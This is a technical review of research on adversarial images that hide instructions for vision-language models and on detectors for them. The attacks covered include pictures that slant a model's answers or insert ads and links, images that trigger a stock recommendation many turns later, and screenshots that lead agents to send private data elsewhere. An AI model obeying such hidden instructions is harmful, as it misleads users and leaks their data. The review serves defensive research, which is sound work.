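Most attacks in these comparisons ask for harmful content or push a model past its safety rules. An attacker may want something milder, such as a favourable slant, an advertisement or a link. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies pictures that carry hidden meta-instructions of this kind. In one example, LLaVA is shown a chart of a share price. Its answers are still about the chart, but depending on the hidden instruction, it interprets the chart as good or bad news, or adds an advertisement or a web address.

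### Two conditions for success

Zhang and colleagues define success with two yes-or-no tests. In simplified notation:

aim(answer) = 1 if the answer has the property that the attacker wants

fit(question, image, answer) = 1 if the answer is an appropriate reply to the question about the image

The attack succeeds only if both equal 1. The altered picture must also look like the original to a person.

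A jailbreak image only has to meet the first condition, because the attacker who submits it doesn't care whether the harmful text relates to the picture. With a meta-instruction, an answer that ignored the chart would alert the user to the attack.

The tests covered three open VLMs, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, all built on language models from 2023. The attacks had twelve aims: a positive, negative or neutral tone; formal or informal style; English, French or Spanish; a Republican or Democratic slant; an advertisement; and a link. ChatGPT generated 100 questions for each of 15 photographs. The team used 40 questions from each set to make the altered pictures and the other 60 to test them, so the attacker didn't need to know the user's exact words.

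ChatGPT judged whether each answer was relevant to the question and the original picture. On average, 96% of the answers from MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA were relevant, as were 98% of those from InstructBLIP. With clean pictures, 98% to 100% of the answers were relevant. Jailbreak images made with the same limit on pixel changes produced no relevant answers.

The share of answers that met the attacker's aim varied much more. The table gives this rate for seven of the twelve aims, with the rate for clean pictures in brackets.

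| Aim | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 51% (0%) | 33% (0%) | 49% (0%) |
| Link | 22% (0%) | 25% (0%) | 31% (0%) |
| Positive tone | 44% (18%) | 41% (13%) | 43% (11%) |
| Negative tone | 33% (16%) | 5% (3%) | 18% (26%) |
| Spanish | 80% (0%) | 21% (0%) | 37% (0%) |
| Republican slant | 45% (0%) | 18% (0%) | 27% (0%) |
| Formal style | 97% (99%) | 99% (98%) | 98% (94%) |

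The high rates for formal style are weak evidence that the attack works, because the models write formally anyway. The attack meant to make answers negative barely worked on LLaVA, and it made InstructBLIP's answers less negative than they were with clean images.

The relevance figures cover all the answers, including those that the attack didn't change. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many answers were relevant and also contained what the attacker wanted, but the two rates set a minimum. If 51% of MiniGPT-4's answers contained the advertisement and 96% were relevant, at least 47% met both conditions. When the attack aimed for a negative tone on LLaVA, the high relevance rate mostly reflects ordinary answers.

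Some hidden instructions worked better than typed ones. LLaVA answered in Spanish 1% of the time when the text prompt asked for it and 21% of the time when the picture carried the instruction. For the advertisement, the rates were 9% and 33%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on image descriptions suppressed some of the underlying language model's abilities and that the altered pictures bring them back. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that ignores a typed instruction will also ignore it when it is hidden in a picture.

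The team also tried pictures made for MiniGPT-4 on other models. On four open models, positive answers rose from an average of 16% with clean pictures to 39%. These pictures transferred better than the jailbreak images Schaeffer and colleagues studied, but changing the tone of an answer is a much easier target, and the team chose the most successful of ten versions of each picture. The attack mostly failed on GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024. Positive answers fell from 28% to 23%, and negative ones rose only from 5% to 6%. Neutral answers rose from 67% to 83%, but that would hardly help someone trying to promote a stock.

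### Defences that change or compare the picture

Zhang and colleagues tested defences that work on the picture. They didn't run Llama Guard, which they consider a tool for other kinds of content. Three of the defences alter the picture before the model processes it: JPEG compression, random noise, and DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations. The table gives the share of MiniGPT-4's answers that had the tone the attacker wanted.

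| Picture and defence | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture, no defence | 18% | 16% |
| Altered picture, no defence | 44% | 33% |
| Altered picture, JPEG | 23% | 10% |
| Altered picture, noise | 66% | 32% |
| Altered picture, DiffPure | 23% | 11% |

Compression and DiffPure brought the rates close to those for clean pictures. The paper describes noise as similarly effective, but this is inconsistent with its figures, in which positive answers became more common with noise.

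An attacker who prepared for the defences did better. When the attack used a visible patch, 52% of the answers were still positive after compression, and 25% after DiffPure. A visible patch could make a person suspicious, so this version of the attack is less stealthy.

The fourth defence compares the encoder's vector for a picture with its vectors for flipped, blurred or otherwise altered copies. The vectors should be less alike when the picture contains a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. On MiniGPT-4, the average cosine similarity was 0.86 for clean pictures and 0.61 for malicious ones, a gap wide enough to place a threshold in. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the scores overlapped so much that Zhang and colleagues doubt the defence would work.

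### The stock chart, detector by detector

Suppose a user uploads a chart with a hidden instruction to be positive and asks, "Does this price chart call for buying the stock?" The model's answer is a fluent, optimistic reading of the chart.

The typed text is an ordinary question, and a perplexity filter applied to it gives the same score as it would with a clean chart. Scoring the answer is also unlikely to help, because a model might write the same sentences about any rising share.

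GradSafe would probably miss the chart for the same reason it would miss the résumé. "Sure" is a natural way to begin the answer, so there is no reason for the gradients to resemble those of the unsafe references.

Gradient Cuff counts refusals, but the model refuses neither the original request nor its slightly altered versions. A model that sometimes refuses investment questions might produce a higher score, but it would do so with a clean chart too.

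JailGuard has a better chance of detecting this attack because it compares the model's answers across altered copies of the picture. If blurring weakens the perturbation, some answers may turn neutral, but the measured divergence could be small, as with the résumé summaries. Rotating a chart far enough also makes a rising line fall, so answers about a benign chart could diverge more than those about the malicious one.

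Self-detection gives the model a chart and a polite question, and ECSO checks whether the answer is harmful, unsafe and unethical. An optimistic opinion about a share doesn't look like any of these. Some lists of harms, such as MM-SafetyBench's, include financial advice, and a guard with such a list might flag the answer. But it would also flag an honest answer to the same question, so the extra detections would come with matching false alarms. A judge could instead be asked whether the answer is biased, but it would have to read the chart correctly to decide whether the optimism is justified.

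### How much a question and one answer can reveal

Detectors that read only text face a limit that better design can't remove. Suppose a detector receives the user's question and one answer. Let N be the probability distribution of these question-answer pairs when the images are normal, and M the distribution when they are malicious. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest gap in the probability they give to any event:

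TV(M, N) = max over events E of | M(E) − N(E) |

An event is any set of question-answer pairs, such as all pairs whose answer recommends buying. The distance is 0 if the attack leaves the distribution unchanged and 1 if normal and malicious images never produce the same pair.

At a given threshold, the detector flags some set of pairs F. Its TPR is M(F) and its FPR is N(F). Since F is itself an event, the gap between the two rates can't exceed the largest gap:

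TPR − FPR = M(F) − N(F) ≤ TV(M, N)

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state this bound for telling machine-written text from human text, but it holds for any two distributions. With a distance of 0.2 and an FPR of 1%, a detector can catch at most 21% of the attacks. A larger judge, longer reasoning or a better perplexity formula can't raise that limit, because each would use the same question and answer.

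The limit on TPR at each FPR also limits the area under the curve. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives the result and states it for two arbitrary distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV² / 2

| Distance | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 6% | 54.9% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 87.5% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 99.5% |

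Even the best detector can fall well short of these ceilings. Suppose 40% of normal answers and 60% of attacked ones recommend buying, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance is then 0.2. A detector that flags every recommendation has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, the largest gap that distance allows. To bring the FPR down to 1%, it would have to flag one recommendation in 40 at random, and would catch only 1.5% of the attacks. A detector could come close to the 21% ceiling at that FPR only if attacked answers contained something that normal answers almost never do.

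The success rates in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* give a minimum for the total variation distance between attacked and normal answers, because that distance is at least the difference in how often the attacker's chosen property appears in each. On MiniGPT-4, an advertisement appeared in 51% of attacked answers and no normal ones, so the distance was at least 0.51. A filter that searched for that advertisement could have caught about half of the attacks with no false alarms. On LLaVA, the minimum is 0.28 for a positive tone and 0.02 for a negative tone.

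The attacker therefore can't both change the answers often and keep the distance small. But the detector has to measure the right property, and a mixture of attacks can hide changes in that property. If half of the attackers want users to buy a share and half want them to sell, recommendations to buy might be as common among the attacked answers as among normal ones. The distance for the mixture would then be smaller than for either group alone.

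### What lies outside the limit

The ceiling applies only to a detector that receives one answer and no image. If the detector also receives the image, the distributions include its pixels, and the distance between them could be close to 1 even when the answers are indistinguishable. A higher ceiling doesn't guarantee a better result, since the detector still has to use the extra information. The ceiling also doesn't apply to GradSafe on a VLM or to perplexity with the image as context, because the image affects their scores, though not necessarily in a way that helps detection.

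Comparing answers to altered versions of an image also avoids this limit, because the detector has more than one answer to examine. In the compression test, positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 23%, so the answers to at least 21% of the questions must have changed from positive to another kind. A detector could look for this change if compression rarely altered the tone of answers about clean pictures, but the published test doesn't include compressed clean pictures.

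A third possibility is to pool many answers. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance between two sets of n independent answers grows with n and approaches 1:

TV for n answers ≈ 1 − exp(−n × c)

The constant c is positive whenever the two distributions differ, and the approximation holds for large n. In the example with recommendations at 40% and 60%, a detector that collects 100 answers and raises an alarm if more than half recommend buying would catch about 97% of the attacks, with an FPR of about 1.7%. The number of answers a detector needs is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for one answer.

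Chakraborty and colleagues consider cases such as a social media account whose many posts were all written by a person or all by a machine. A service could similarly pool the answers that many users received about one widely shared picture, but it would need to know how the model would have answered questions about a clean version. An honest chart of a company whose shares have risen steadily may get 90% favourable answers. Sampling the model repeatedly would measure that rate precisely without showing whether it is suspicious.

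Pooling the answers within one conversation can fail too. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) describes pictures that stay harmless until the user raises a particular subject. A VLM usually keeps an uploaded picture in its context for the whole conversation, so the picture can still affect an answer many turns later. In one scenario, the user asks about a landmark, discusses other things and eventually asks which stock to buy. The model then recommends the one the attacker chose. Other scenarios involve a phone, a political party and a car that doesn't exist.

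Schlarmann and Hein count an attack as successful only if the attacker's message appears in the answer about the chosen subject and in none of the earlier answers. They report successes after more than 25 unrelated turns on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, all more recent than the models in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. A detector that checked only the first few answers would miss the attack, and one that averaged over the whole conversation would mix one manipulated answer with 25 or more normal ones. The attacker needs the model's weights, although Schlarmann and Hein also report some success on fine-tuned versions of the attacked models.

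### What the detectors caught in a test

In practice, detectors miss only some of these attacks. Zhong and colleagues tested detectors on images with meta-instructions, grouped by the same five kinds of aim. The table shows AUROC in percent for three methods originally designed to detect jailbreaks.

| Detector and model | Language | Politics | Formality | Advertisement | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
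| Perplexity, LLaVA-1.6 | 71.82 | 79.27 | 62.34 | 92.36 | 92.52 | 79.66 |
| GradSafe, LLaVA-1.6 | 72.80 | 63.97 | 66.94 | 60.70 | 61.45 | 65.17 |
| JailGuard, LLaVA-1.6 | 67.94 | 68.23 | 71.00 | 61.27 | 64.36 | 66.56 |
| Perplexity, Phi-3 | 89.89 | 84.62 | 87.13 | 89.94 | 88.08 | 87.93 |
| GradSafe, Phi-3 | 73.46 | 57.39 | 70.45 | 53.75 | 63.07 | 63.62 |
| JailGuard, Phi-3 | 72.67 | 74.48 | 75.29 | 70.38 | 66.24 | 71.81 |

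On LLaVA-1.6, VLMGuard averaged 92.87% and DE-FIVE 95.35%.

As expected from its design, GradSafe had a lower average AUROC on these attacks than on jailbreak images, by about 26 points on LLaVA-1.6 and 19 points on Phi-3. It still did better than guessing, so the altered pictures must have shifted the gradients slightly towards the unsafe references.

Perplexity did much better than the stock-chart example suggests. If both groups used the same questions, the score must have depended on the picture or the answer, as with the jailbreak images. If Zhong and colleagues scored the answers, the 92% for advertisements makes sense, because a recommendation to invest is surprising text in a description of a photograph.

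The 92.5% AUROC for tone is harder to explain. Under the AUROC bound, a value that high requires a distance of at least 0.61 between the two sets of scores. In the original attack on an earlier LLaVA, the share of answers with the desired tone rose by at most 28 percentage points. The perplexity score therefore probably responded to something besides tone, such as odd wording that the perturbation caused by accident. An attacker who knew about the filter might be able to remove such side effects, but this wasn't tested.

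Some of the low scores may come from attacks that ask for what the model would have done anyway. The 300 malicious pictures equal 25 harmless ones times the twelve original aims, which include answering in English and in a formal style. A picture meant to make the model answer in English counts as an attack even when the question is in English, because the label depends on the attacker's intention. If perplexity detected those attacks only at chance and they made up a third of the language group, its 71.8% for the group on LLaVA-1.6 would require about 83% on the French and Spanish attacks.

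All these figures are also uncertain because the test used only 25 harmless pictures. Each came with 20 questions, making 500 harmless prompts, but questions about the same picture aren't independent. If each picture counts as one observation, the error in perplexity's 79.66% is about four percentage points by a standard approximation. A single unusual picture accounts for 4% of the harmless prompts, so the test can't show how any detector would perform at an FPR of 1%.

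### When the answer is an action

*Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* covers models that only write answers and leaves agents to future work. An agent is a system in which a model's output operates a browser or computer. The user may never read that output, so an attack can succeed even if the output looks abnormal.

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that work from screenshots. The agent captures the screen, a VLM writes the next commands, and software carries them out as clicks and keystrokes. The attacker controls only part of the screen, such as a desktop background or a picture in a social media post. When the agent captures that picture during a harmless task, the VLM can produce the attacker's commands instead, for example to send private data elsewhere. The researchers report that the pictures also worked with user requests and screen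 layouts that weren't used to make them, though making the pictures required access to the model's weights.

The model's commands go directly to the software that executes them, so a response-side detector has to check each command before it runs. Checking only after the task is finished, or reading only the final message to the user, is too late. The attack may be easier to recognise in the commands than in a slanted answer, because commands that send out private data have no place in a task such as changing a setting. A list of harmful subjects is little help here, because the same command can be proper in one task and theft in another, so the detector also needs the user's request as input.

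A detector can also check the screenshots before the agent acts. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve detectors on attacks against web agents. The next table shows the share of images flagged by two of the image detectors, GPT-4o as a judge and JailGuard.

| Images | GPT-4o as judge | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, messages and pop-ups with written instructions | 94% | 8% |
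| Instructions in users' posts | 93% | 4% |
| Forms that collect personal data | 78% | 6% |
| Pop-ups that attract clicks | 75% | 8% |
| Product pictures with faint perturbations | 3% | 13% |
| Screenshots of pages with those product pictures | 0% | 4% |
| Whole pages with faint perturbations | 0% | 5% |
| Harmless screenshots | 0.3% | 5% |

GPT-4o caught most of the attacks that a person could have noticed, with very few false alarms, but it missed nearly all the faint perturbations. A newer judge might read visible instructions better, but it could not detect a perturbation that has no effect on it.

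JailGuard flagged perturbed pages about as often as harmless screenshots, so its alarms barely helped tell the two apart. This may be because JailGuard used MiniGPT-4 to describe each image, while the attackers had made the perturbations for other models. If a perturbation doesn't affect MiniGPT-4, altering the image to break the perturbation won't change MiniGPT-4's answers. JailGuard might do better using the agent's own model, but that model would have to generate several extra answers for every screenshot.

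The detectors that read text also did poorly when the attack avoided direct instructions. Some of the perturbed product pictures caused a separate captioning model to write misleading captions for the agent. GPT-4o, reading only the captions, caught 40% of those that contained an explicit instruction and none of those that didn't. In another test, the researchers reworded malicious posts by hand to remove explicit commands while keeping the posts' purpose, and GPT-4o's true positive rate fell from 70% to 36%.

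False alarms are also more frequent for agents, because a page contains many pieces of text. *WAInjectBench* estimates that a combination of text detectors with a false positive rate of 2.5% per comment would wrongly flag 15.5% of pages with an average of 6.7 comments, if the errors were independent. At that rate, an agent that visited ten such pages per task would finish about one harmless task in five without an alarm.

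A screenshot can also contain no evidence of the attack. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), ordinary-looking pop-ups led to harmful links that the screenshot didn't show. A detector retrained on such pages stopped every attack but also flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups.

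## What image-side and activation-based detectors add

When the question is innocent and the answer reads normally, the remaining evidence of an attack is in the image and the model's activations. A detector that examines these doesn't depend on the answer looking harmful.

### Comparing an image with a cleaned copy

MirrorCheck and CIDER, both from 2024, compare the submitted image with a regenerated or denoised copy, using embeddings (the vectors an encoder produces). A faint perturbation should disappear from the copy, so the embedding should change more for an attack than for an ordinary photograph. Both methods need an extra model to make the copy.

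This can work only if there is a perturbation to remove. Most attacks in the three test sets of Fang and colleagues are instead harmful requests or written jailbreaks. MirrorCheck's AUROC was only 50% to 53% on the two VLGuard-based sets and 63% to 66% on JailBreakV, while CIDER's was between 57% and 62% on all three.

*From “Sure” to “Sorry”* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CIDER separately on different kinds of attack, allowing a false positive rate of at most 5%. On LLaVA-1.5, CIDER caught 77% of the images with optimised perturbations but only 1% of the FigStep images, which contain written requests. Denoising leaves the words legible, so the denoised copy contains the same request as the original.

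MirrorCheck also performed better on perturbed images. On LLaVA-1.6, Zhong and colleagues measured its AUROC at 83% for jailbreak images and 72% for images with meta-instructions.

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports higher averages on LLaVA-1.6, 76% for MirrorCheck and 75% for CIDER. But these averages include text-only prompts, and MirrorCheck's score of 79% on one text-only set is hard to explain because the method compares images.

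### How DE-FIVE scores an image

DE-FIVE, the detector of Zhong and colleagues, adds a score computed from the pixels to one computed from the encoder's vectors. The pixel score uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a clear sky, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. If M is the strength of each pattern, the first part of the score is

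energy ratio = (sum of M² at high frequencies) / (sum of M² at low frequencies)

The other part measures how evenly the strength is spread. DE-FIVE divides each M by the total to get shares q that add up to 1, and computes

evenness term = sum of q × log q

The evenness term is −1.39 when four patterns have equal shares, and −0.17 when one has a share of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. A more even spectrum therefore gives a lower value, although Zhong and colleagues describe the opposite relationship. The pixel score is the average of the energy ratio and the evenness term.

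On LLaVA-1.6, the pixel score alone had an AUROC of about 87% for both meta-instructions and jailbreak images. Its AUROC varied by only half a percentage point across the five kinds of meta-instruction, while perplexity's ranged from 62% to 93%. This is consistent with the pixel score's design, which doesn't use the text that the hidden instruction makes the model write.

Resizing an image or saving it in another format changes its frequencies, which might also affect the pixel score. Zhong and colleagues don't say whether the harmless images went through the same steps as the malicious ones.

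For the encoder score, DE-FIVE makes 50 copies of the image, each with a random 99% of it masked. It compares the encoder's average vector for these copies with its vector for the whole image:

shift(image) = average of E(masked copies) − E(image)

Zhong and colleagues expect masking to destroy the effect of a perturbation, so malicious images should shift in a characteristic direction. DE-FIVE averages the shifts of 32 known malicious images and measures how closely a new image's shift matches that reference:

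encoder score = cos(shift(image), average malicious shift)

This score alone reached an AUROC of 92% on meta-instructions and 93% on jailbreak images. With 64 reference images, both figures rose to about 95%. The final score is a weighted sum:

total = α × pixel score + (1 − α) × encoder score

Suppose α is 0.2. An image with a pixel score of −3.0 and an encoder score of 0.6 gets a total of −0.12, while one with −3.2 and 0.1 gets −0.56. The first image is more suspicious, mainly because of its encoder score.

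Zhong and colleagues chose α based on its results in the tests they report. This choice affected the ranking for jailbreak images but matters little for meta-instructions, where lowering α from 0.2 to 0.1 would have reduced the AUROC only from 95.4% to 95.0%. Raising α to 0.5 would have reduced the AUROC to 91.8%, slightly worse than the encoder score alone.

DE-FIVE needs no training, but it needs those 32 confirmed attacks. Zhong and colleagues don't say whether they kept the reference images out of the test. Neither score uses the typed question, so the meta-instruction test measured false alarms on just 25 harmless inputs.

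The test also included no instructions written in legible words. A sentence typed into a résumé adds no fragile pixel pattern, so there is no obvious reason for either part of DE-FIVE to flag it.

### Traces of a refusal in the activations

A model may begin to process a harmful request as something to refuse, even if it then answers it. HiddenDetect (Jiang et al.) checks the activations in the model's layers for signs of this before the answer starts.

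It uses a list of 20 tokens associated with refusals and warnings, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". The refusal vector r has a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. At each layer, HiddenDetect takes the activation at the last position of the prompt and converts it into a score for every token. This conversion normally happens only after the final layer. It then computes

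F(layer) = cos(token scores at that layer, r)

A few safe and unsafe example prompts show which layers best separate the two groups. In LLaVA-1.6, these are layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under F across the selected layers. For example, F values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.014 at four neighbouring layers give an area of 0.047, while values of 0.005, 0.006, 0.007 and 0.006 give 0.0185.

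Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal peaked in later layers for jailbreaks with generated images than for text-only jailbreaks. Attacks were more likely to succeed when the peak came in a later layer.

HiddenDetect reports an average AUROC of 92% on LLaVA-1.6, 90% on CogVLM and 83% on Qwen-VL. Fang and colleagues measured 89% on LLaVA-1.6 and 77% on Qwen2.5-VL. When they took both harmless and malicious prompts from VLGuard, the AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL was 68.76%, compared with 70% to 83% on the three sets that mixed sources. Differences between the sources may have raised the scores on the mixed sets, but HiddenDetect was already weak on one of them, at 70%.

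A model that readily answers VLGuard's requests for financial and medical advice may produce little refusal signal. Quiet attacks pose the same problem, as they do for GradSafe, because they give the model no reason to refuse. Jiang and colleagues tested only jailbreaks and openly unsafe requests.

### VLMGuard learns from unlabelled requests

Labelled attacks are scarce and go out of date, so Fang and colleagues designed VLMGuard to learn from a service's own traffic. It starts with a pool of unlabelled requests, most of them harmless. For each request, it takes the activation vector f at the last position of one layer and subtracts the pool's average vector, μ.

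VLMGuard then applies singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. If v₁ to vₖ are the leading directions and λ₁ to λₖ measure the spread along them, the projection score is

score = (1/k) × [ λ₁ × (v₁ · (f − μ))² + … + λₖ × (vₖ · (f − μ))² ]

Suppose k is 2, λ₁ is 10 and λ₂ is 4. A request that lies 3 units from the average along v₁ and 1 unit along v₂ scores ½ × (10 × 9 + 4 × 1), or 47. One that lies 1 unit along v₁ and 2 along v₂ scores 13.

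Because most requests are harmless, the average lies close to them. Rare attacks should lie further away and pull the leading directions towards themselves. Fang and colleagues prove a condition under which this happens. If π is the share of attacks and Δ is the distance between the average harmless and average malicious vectors, the difference between the groups contributes

π × (1 − π) × Δ²

to the variance along the line that joins the two averages. The proof guarantees that v₁ points roughly along this line if the contribution is at least twice the largest variance within the groups. With π at 0.5%, Δ would have to be about 20 standard deviations.

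That is a demanding condition, but VLMGuard doesn't depend on v₁ alone. In the pools with 0.5% attacks, the ten leading directions together captured 80% to 89% of the squared distance between the averages.

Unusual wording can also raise a harmless request's projection score. When Fang and colleagues translated harmless prompts into another language and back, the prompts' scores rose and overlapped more with those of attacks. VLMGuard therefore uses the projection score only to provisionally label requests as malicious if they score above a threshold and harmless otherwise. It then trains a small neural network on those labels and uses the network's output to score new requests. The translated prompts affected this output much less.

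Many of the provisional labels are wrong. In one pool of 1,281 requests that contained six attacks, the projection score selected 20, of which only five were attacks. The network trained on these labels still had an AUROC of 92% on the test set. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the network's use of the whole activation vector instead of a few directions.

The 100 labelled prompts used to tune VLMGuard may also have contributed. Even if only 10 were malicious, they would outnumber the attacks in that pool.

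Collecting more ordinary traffic can make VLMGuard worse. Increasing the number of harmless requests in the pool from 100 to 1,275, while keeping the number of attacks the same, lowered AUROC from 97.8% to 92.0%. Fang and colleagues suggest periodically removing harmless requests, though an operator would first need a way to identify them.

VLMGuard seems to handle words written in images better than the denoising methods do. When Fang and colleagues moved the harmful text from the prompt into an image, VLMGuard's AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL was 96%, compared with 60% for HiddenDetect. However, every attack in this test had the same typed sentence beside the image and the harmless prompts did not, so some of the separation may come from that sentence.

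The projection score responds to whatever makes a group of requests stand out, whether or not it involves harm or refusal. This may explain why VLMGuard averaged 93% on meta-instructions in Zhong and colleagues' LLaVA-1.6 test.

### Measuring distance to harmless and malicious examples

A harmless request can lie far from normal traffic just because it is unfamiliar. The 2026 paper *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* addresses this by measuring a request's distance from known attacks as well as from normal traffic.

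To choose layers, the method uses pairs of prompts with similar words but different intentions, such as one about sniping deals on a shopping site and one about sniping a person there. It selects the layers where the harmless and malicious vectors are easiest to separate, which are in the middle of the model. A small network then compresses each vector to 256 numbers. It is trained to group examples from the same dataset together and push the harmless and malicious groups apart.

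The paper proposes two ways to score the compressed vector. The first represents each dataset as a cluster and computes

score = distance to nearest harmless cluster − distance to nearest malicious cluster

It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how spread out each cluster is. In one dimension, this is the ordinary distance divided by the cluster's standard deviation. Suppose a request is at 5, a harmless cluster is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a malicious cluster is centred on 8 with a standard deviation of 3. The distances are 5 and 1, so the score is 5 − 1 = 4, which suggests an attack.

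The other version scores a request without clusters, as the distance to the 50th-nearest harmless example minus the distance to the 50th-nearest malicious one. In both versions, a request equally far from harmless and malicious examples scores zero, even if it is unlike anything in the training data.

The test included a type of attack absent from the training data. The table gives the average over 20 training runs at the best of three layers.

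| Score and model | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, LLaVA-1.6 | 98.6% | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| Neighbours, LLaVA-1.6 | 97.7% | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| Clusters, Qwen2.5-VL | 98.1% | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| Neighbours, Qwen2.5-VL | 96.3% | 96.1% | 17.8% |

These false-positive rates are too high for automatic blocking. According to the paper, an operator could set a stricter threshold, and the high AUROC indicates that the TPR would stay high. But a detector could have an AUROC of 98.6% and still catch no attacks at an FPR of 1%, if 1.4% of harmless prompts scored above every attack and the rest scored below.

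The detectors failed on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation when the training data had no examples of them. Adding five to ten examples greatly improved detection. Quiet attacks might also need their own examples, but the experiments cover only jailbreaks.

### Neurons that turn "Sure" into "Sorry"

Activation vectors contain much information unrelated to attacks. Gan and colleagues try to isolate the useful part, which they call JailNeurons. A neuron here is one number in a layer's activation vector.

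Their search starts with jailbreaks that succeeded and looks for neurons that would make the model refuse if switched off. Each neuron gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the layer passes on (1 − m) times its activation. An optimiser then adjusts the mask to minimise

loss = λ × (sum of mask values) − log P("Sorry" | prompt, mask)

The first term keeps the number of masked neurons small, and the second makes a refusal more likely. With λ at 0.1, fewer than 2% of neurons were selected. Switching them off in LLaVA-1.5 raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to between 0.26 and 0.46. Switching off five times as many randomly chosen neurons left the probability at or below 0.005.

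The detector reads these neurons from every third or fifth layer, depending on the model, and passes their values to a linear classifier trained on a few hundred examples. The table shows its TPR on LLaVA-1.5 at an FPR of at most 5%, when the harmless prompts used for training come from MM-Vet.

| Attacks used for training | JailBreakV | FigStep | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
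| FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |

JailBreakV already includes attacks like FigStep, so the perturbed images are the only new type of attack in its row. A detector trained on FigStep alone has much less to generalise from.

The harmless training examples matter as much. When these came from MM-Vet, the false positive rate was at most 2.2% on all five harmless test sets. When they were text-only prompts, the rate rose to between 20% and 29% on the four sets that contain images. Gan and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned superficial differences, such as whether a prompt includes an image.

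Some requests about sensitive subjects also caused false alarms, including one for a list of events in the Second World War. The experiments cover only jailbreaks. The search's target, "Sorry", is unsuitable for a quiet attack, because removing a hidden instruction should produce a neutral answer.

### What the detectors require

| Detector | What it must read | Examples needed | Extra work per request |
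|---|---|---|---|
| DE-FIVE | Pixels and encoder vectors | 32 malicious images | Encoding 50 masked copies |
| HiddenDetect | Activations from many layers | A few safe and unsafe prompts | Comparing activations with a refusal vector |
| VLMGuard | Activations from one layer | Unlabelled requests and 100 labelled ones | 0.25 milliseconds |
| Contrastive scoring | Activations from one layer | About 2,000 labelled prompts | 26 to 36 milliseconds |
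| JailNeurons | Activations from several layers | A few hundred labelled prompts | A linear classifier |

The times exclude the model's own processing of the prompt, which it has to do anyway before answering. Stopping an attack before the model starts its answer can save time. Gan and colleagues' detector took about one second on a FigStep prompt with LLaVA, while a full answer took twelve.

To protect a closed commercial model, Fang and colleagues propose running VLMGuard on a small open VLM and forwarding only the requests that pass. As with GradSafe, this may miss an image perturbed specifically for the closed model. Fang and colleagues also found that attackers who know how activation-based detectors work have broken some of them.

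### Combining early and late checks

An operator with access to the model could check the image and activations before generation, then check the answer before the user receives it. The next table shows what each check would likely catch, based on the tests so far.

| Attack | Pixels and encoder | Activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed jailbreak image | Often | Often | If the answer is harmful |
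| Harmful request written in the image | Rarely | Often | If the answer is harmful |
| Quiet attack with a perturbation | Often, in one small test | Often with VLMGuard, in the same test | Rarely |
| Quiet attack written in words | Probably not | Unknown | Rarely |

The last row describes the résumé attack. Adding a VLM judge that reads the image before the main model answers would help here, since GPT-4o caught most of the visible instructions in the web-agent tests.

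The rule for combining the alarms matters too. Suppose the early check catches 75% of all attacks with an FPR of 1%. The answer check catches 90% of openly harmful answers with an FPR of 2%, and flags quiet attacks no more often than harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Harmful answers caught | Quiet attacks caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block if either check raises an alarm | 97.5% | 75.5% | 3.0% |
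| Block only if both do | 67.5% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

Blocking only when both alarms go off nearly eliminates false positives, but it also lets almost every quiet attack through. If the early check catches only attacks that the answer check would also have caught, blocking when either alarm goes off stops just 90% of the harmful answers.

An early alarm could instead trigger a check that uses more compute. The system might answer the question again using a compressed copy of the image, then ask a judge whether the two answers make different recommendations. Only about 1% of harmless requests would need this check.

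None of the papers on the five detectors in the requirements table tests an early check together with a later check of the answer. DE-FIVE combines two scores, but it computes both before generation. Fang and colleagues describe VLMGuard as one layer of defence among several but don't test it alongside another, and *Representational Contrastive Scoring* leaves monitoring during generation to future work. DAVSP comes closer by using ECSO's answer check to decide when to apply a visual defence, but that defence changes the model's response and doesn't detect attacks. A study measuring the benefit of combining detectors would have to run both checks on the same requests and report how many attacks each catches that the other misses.
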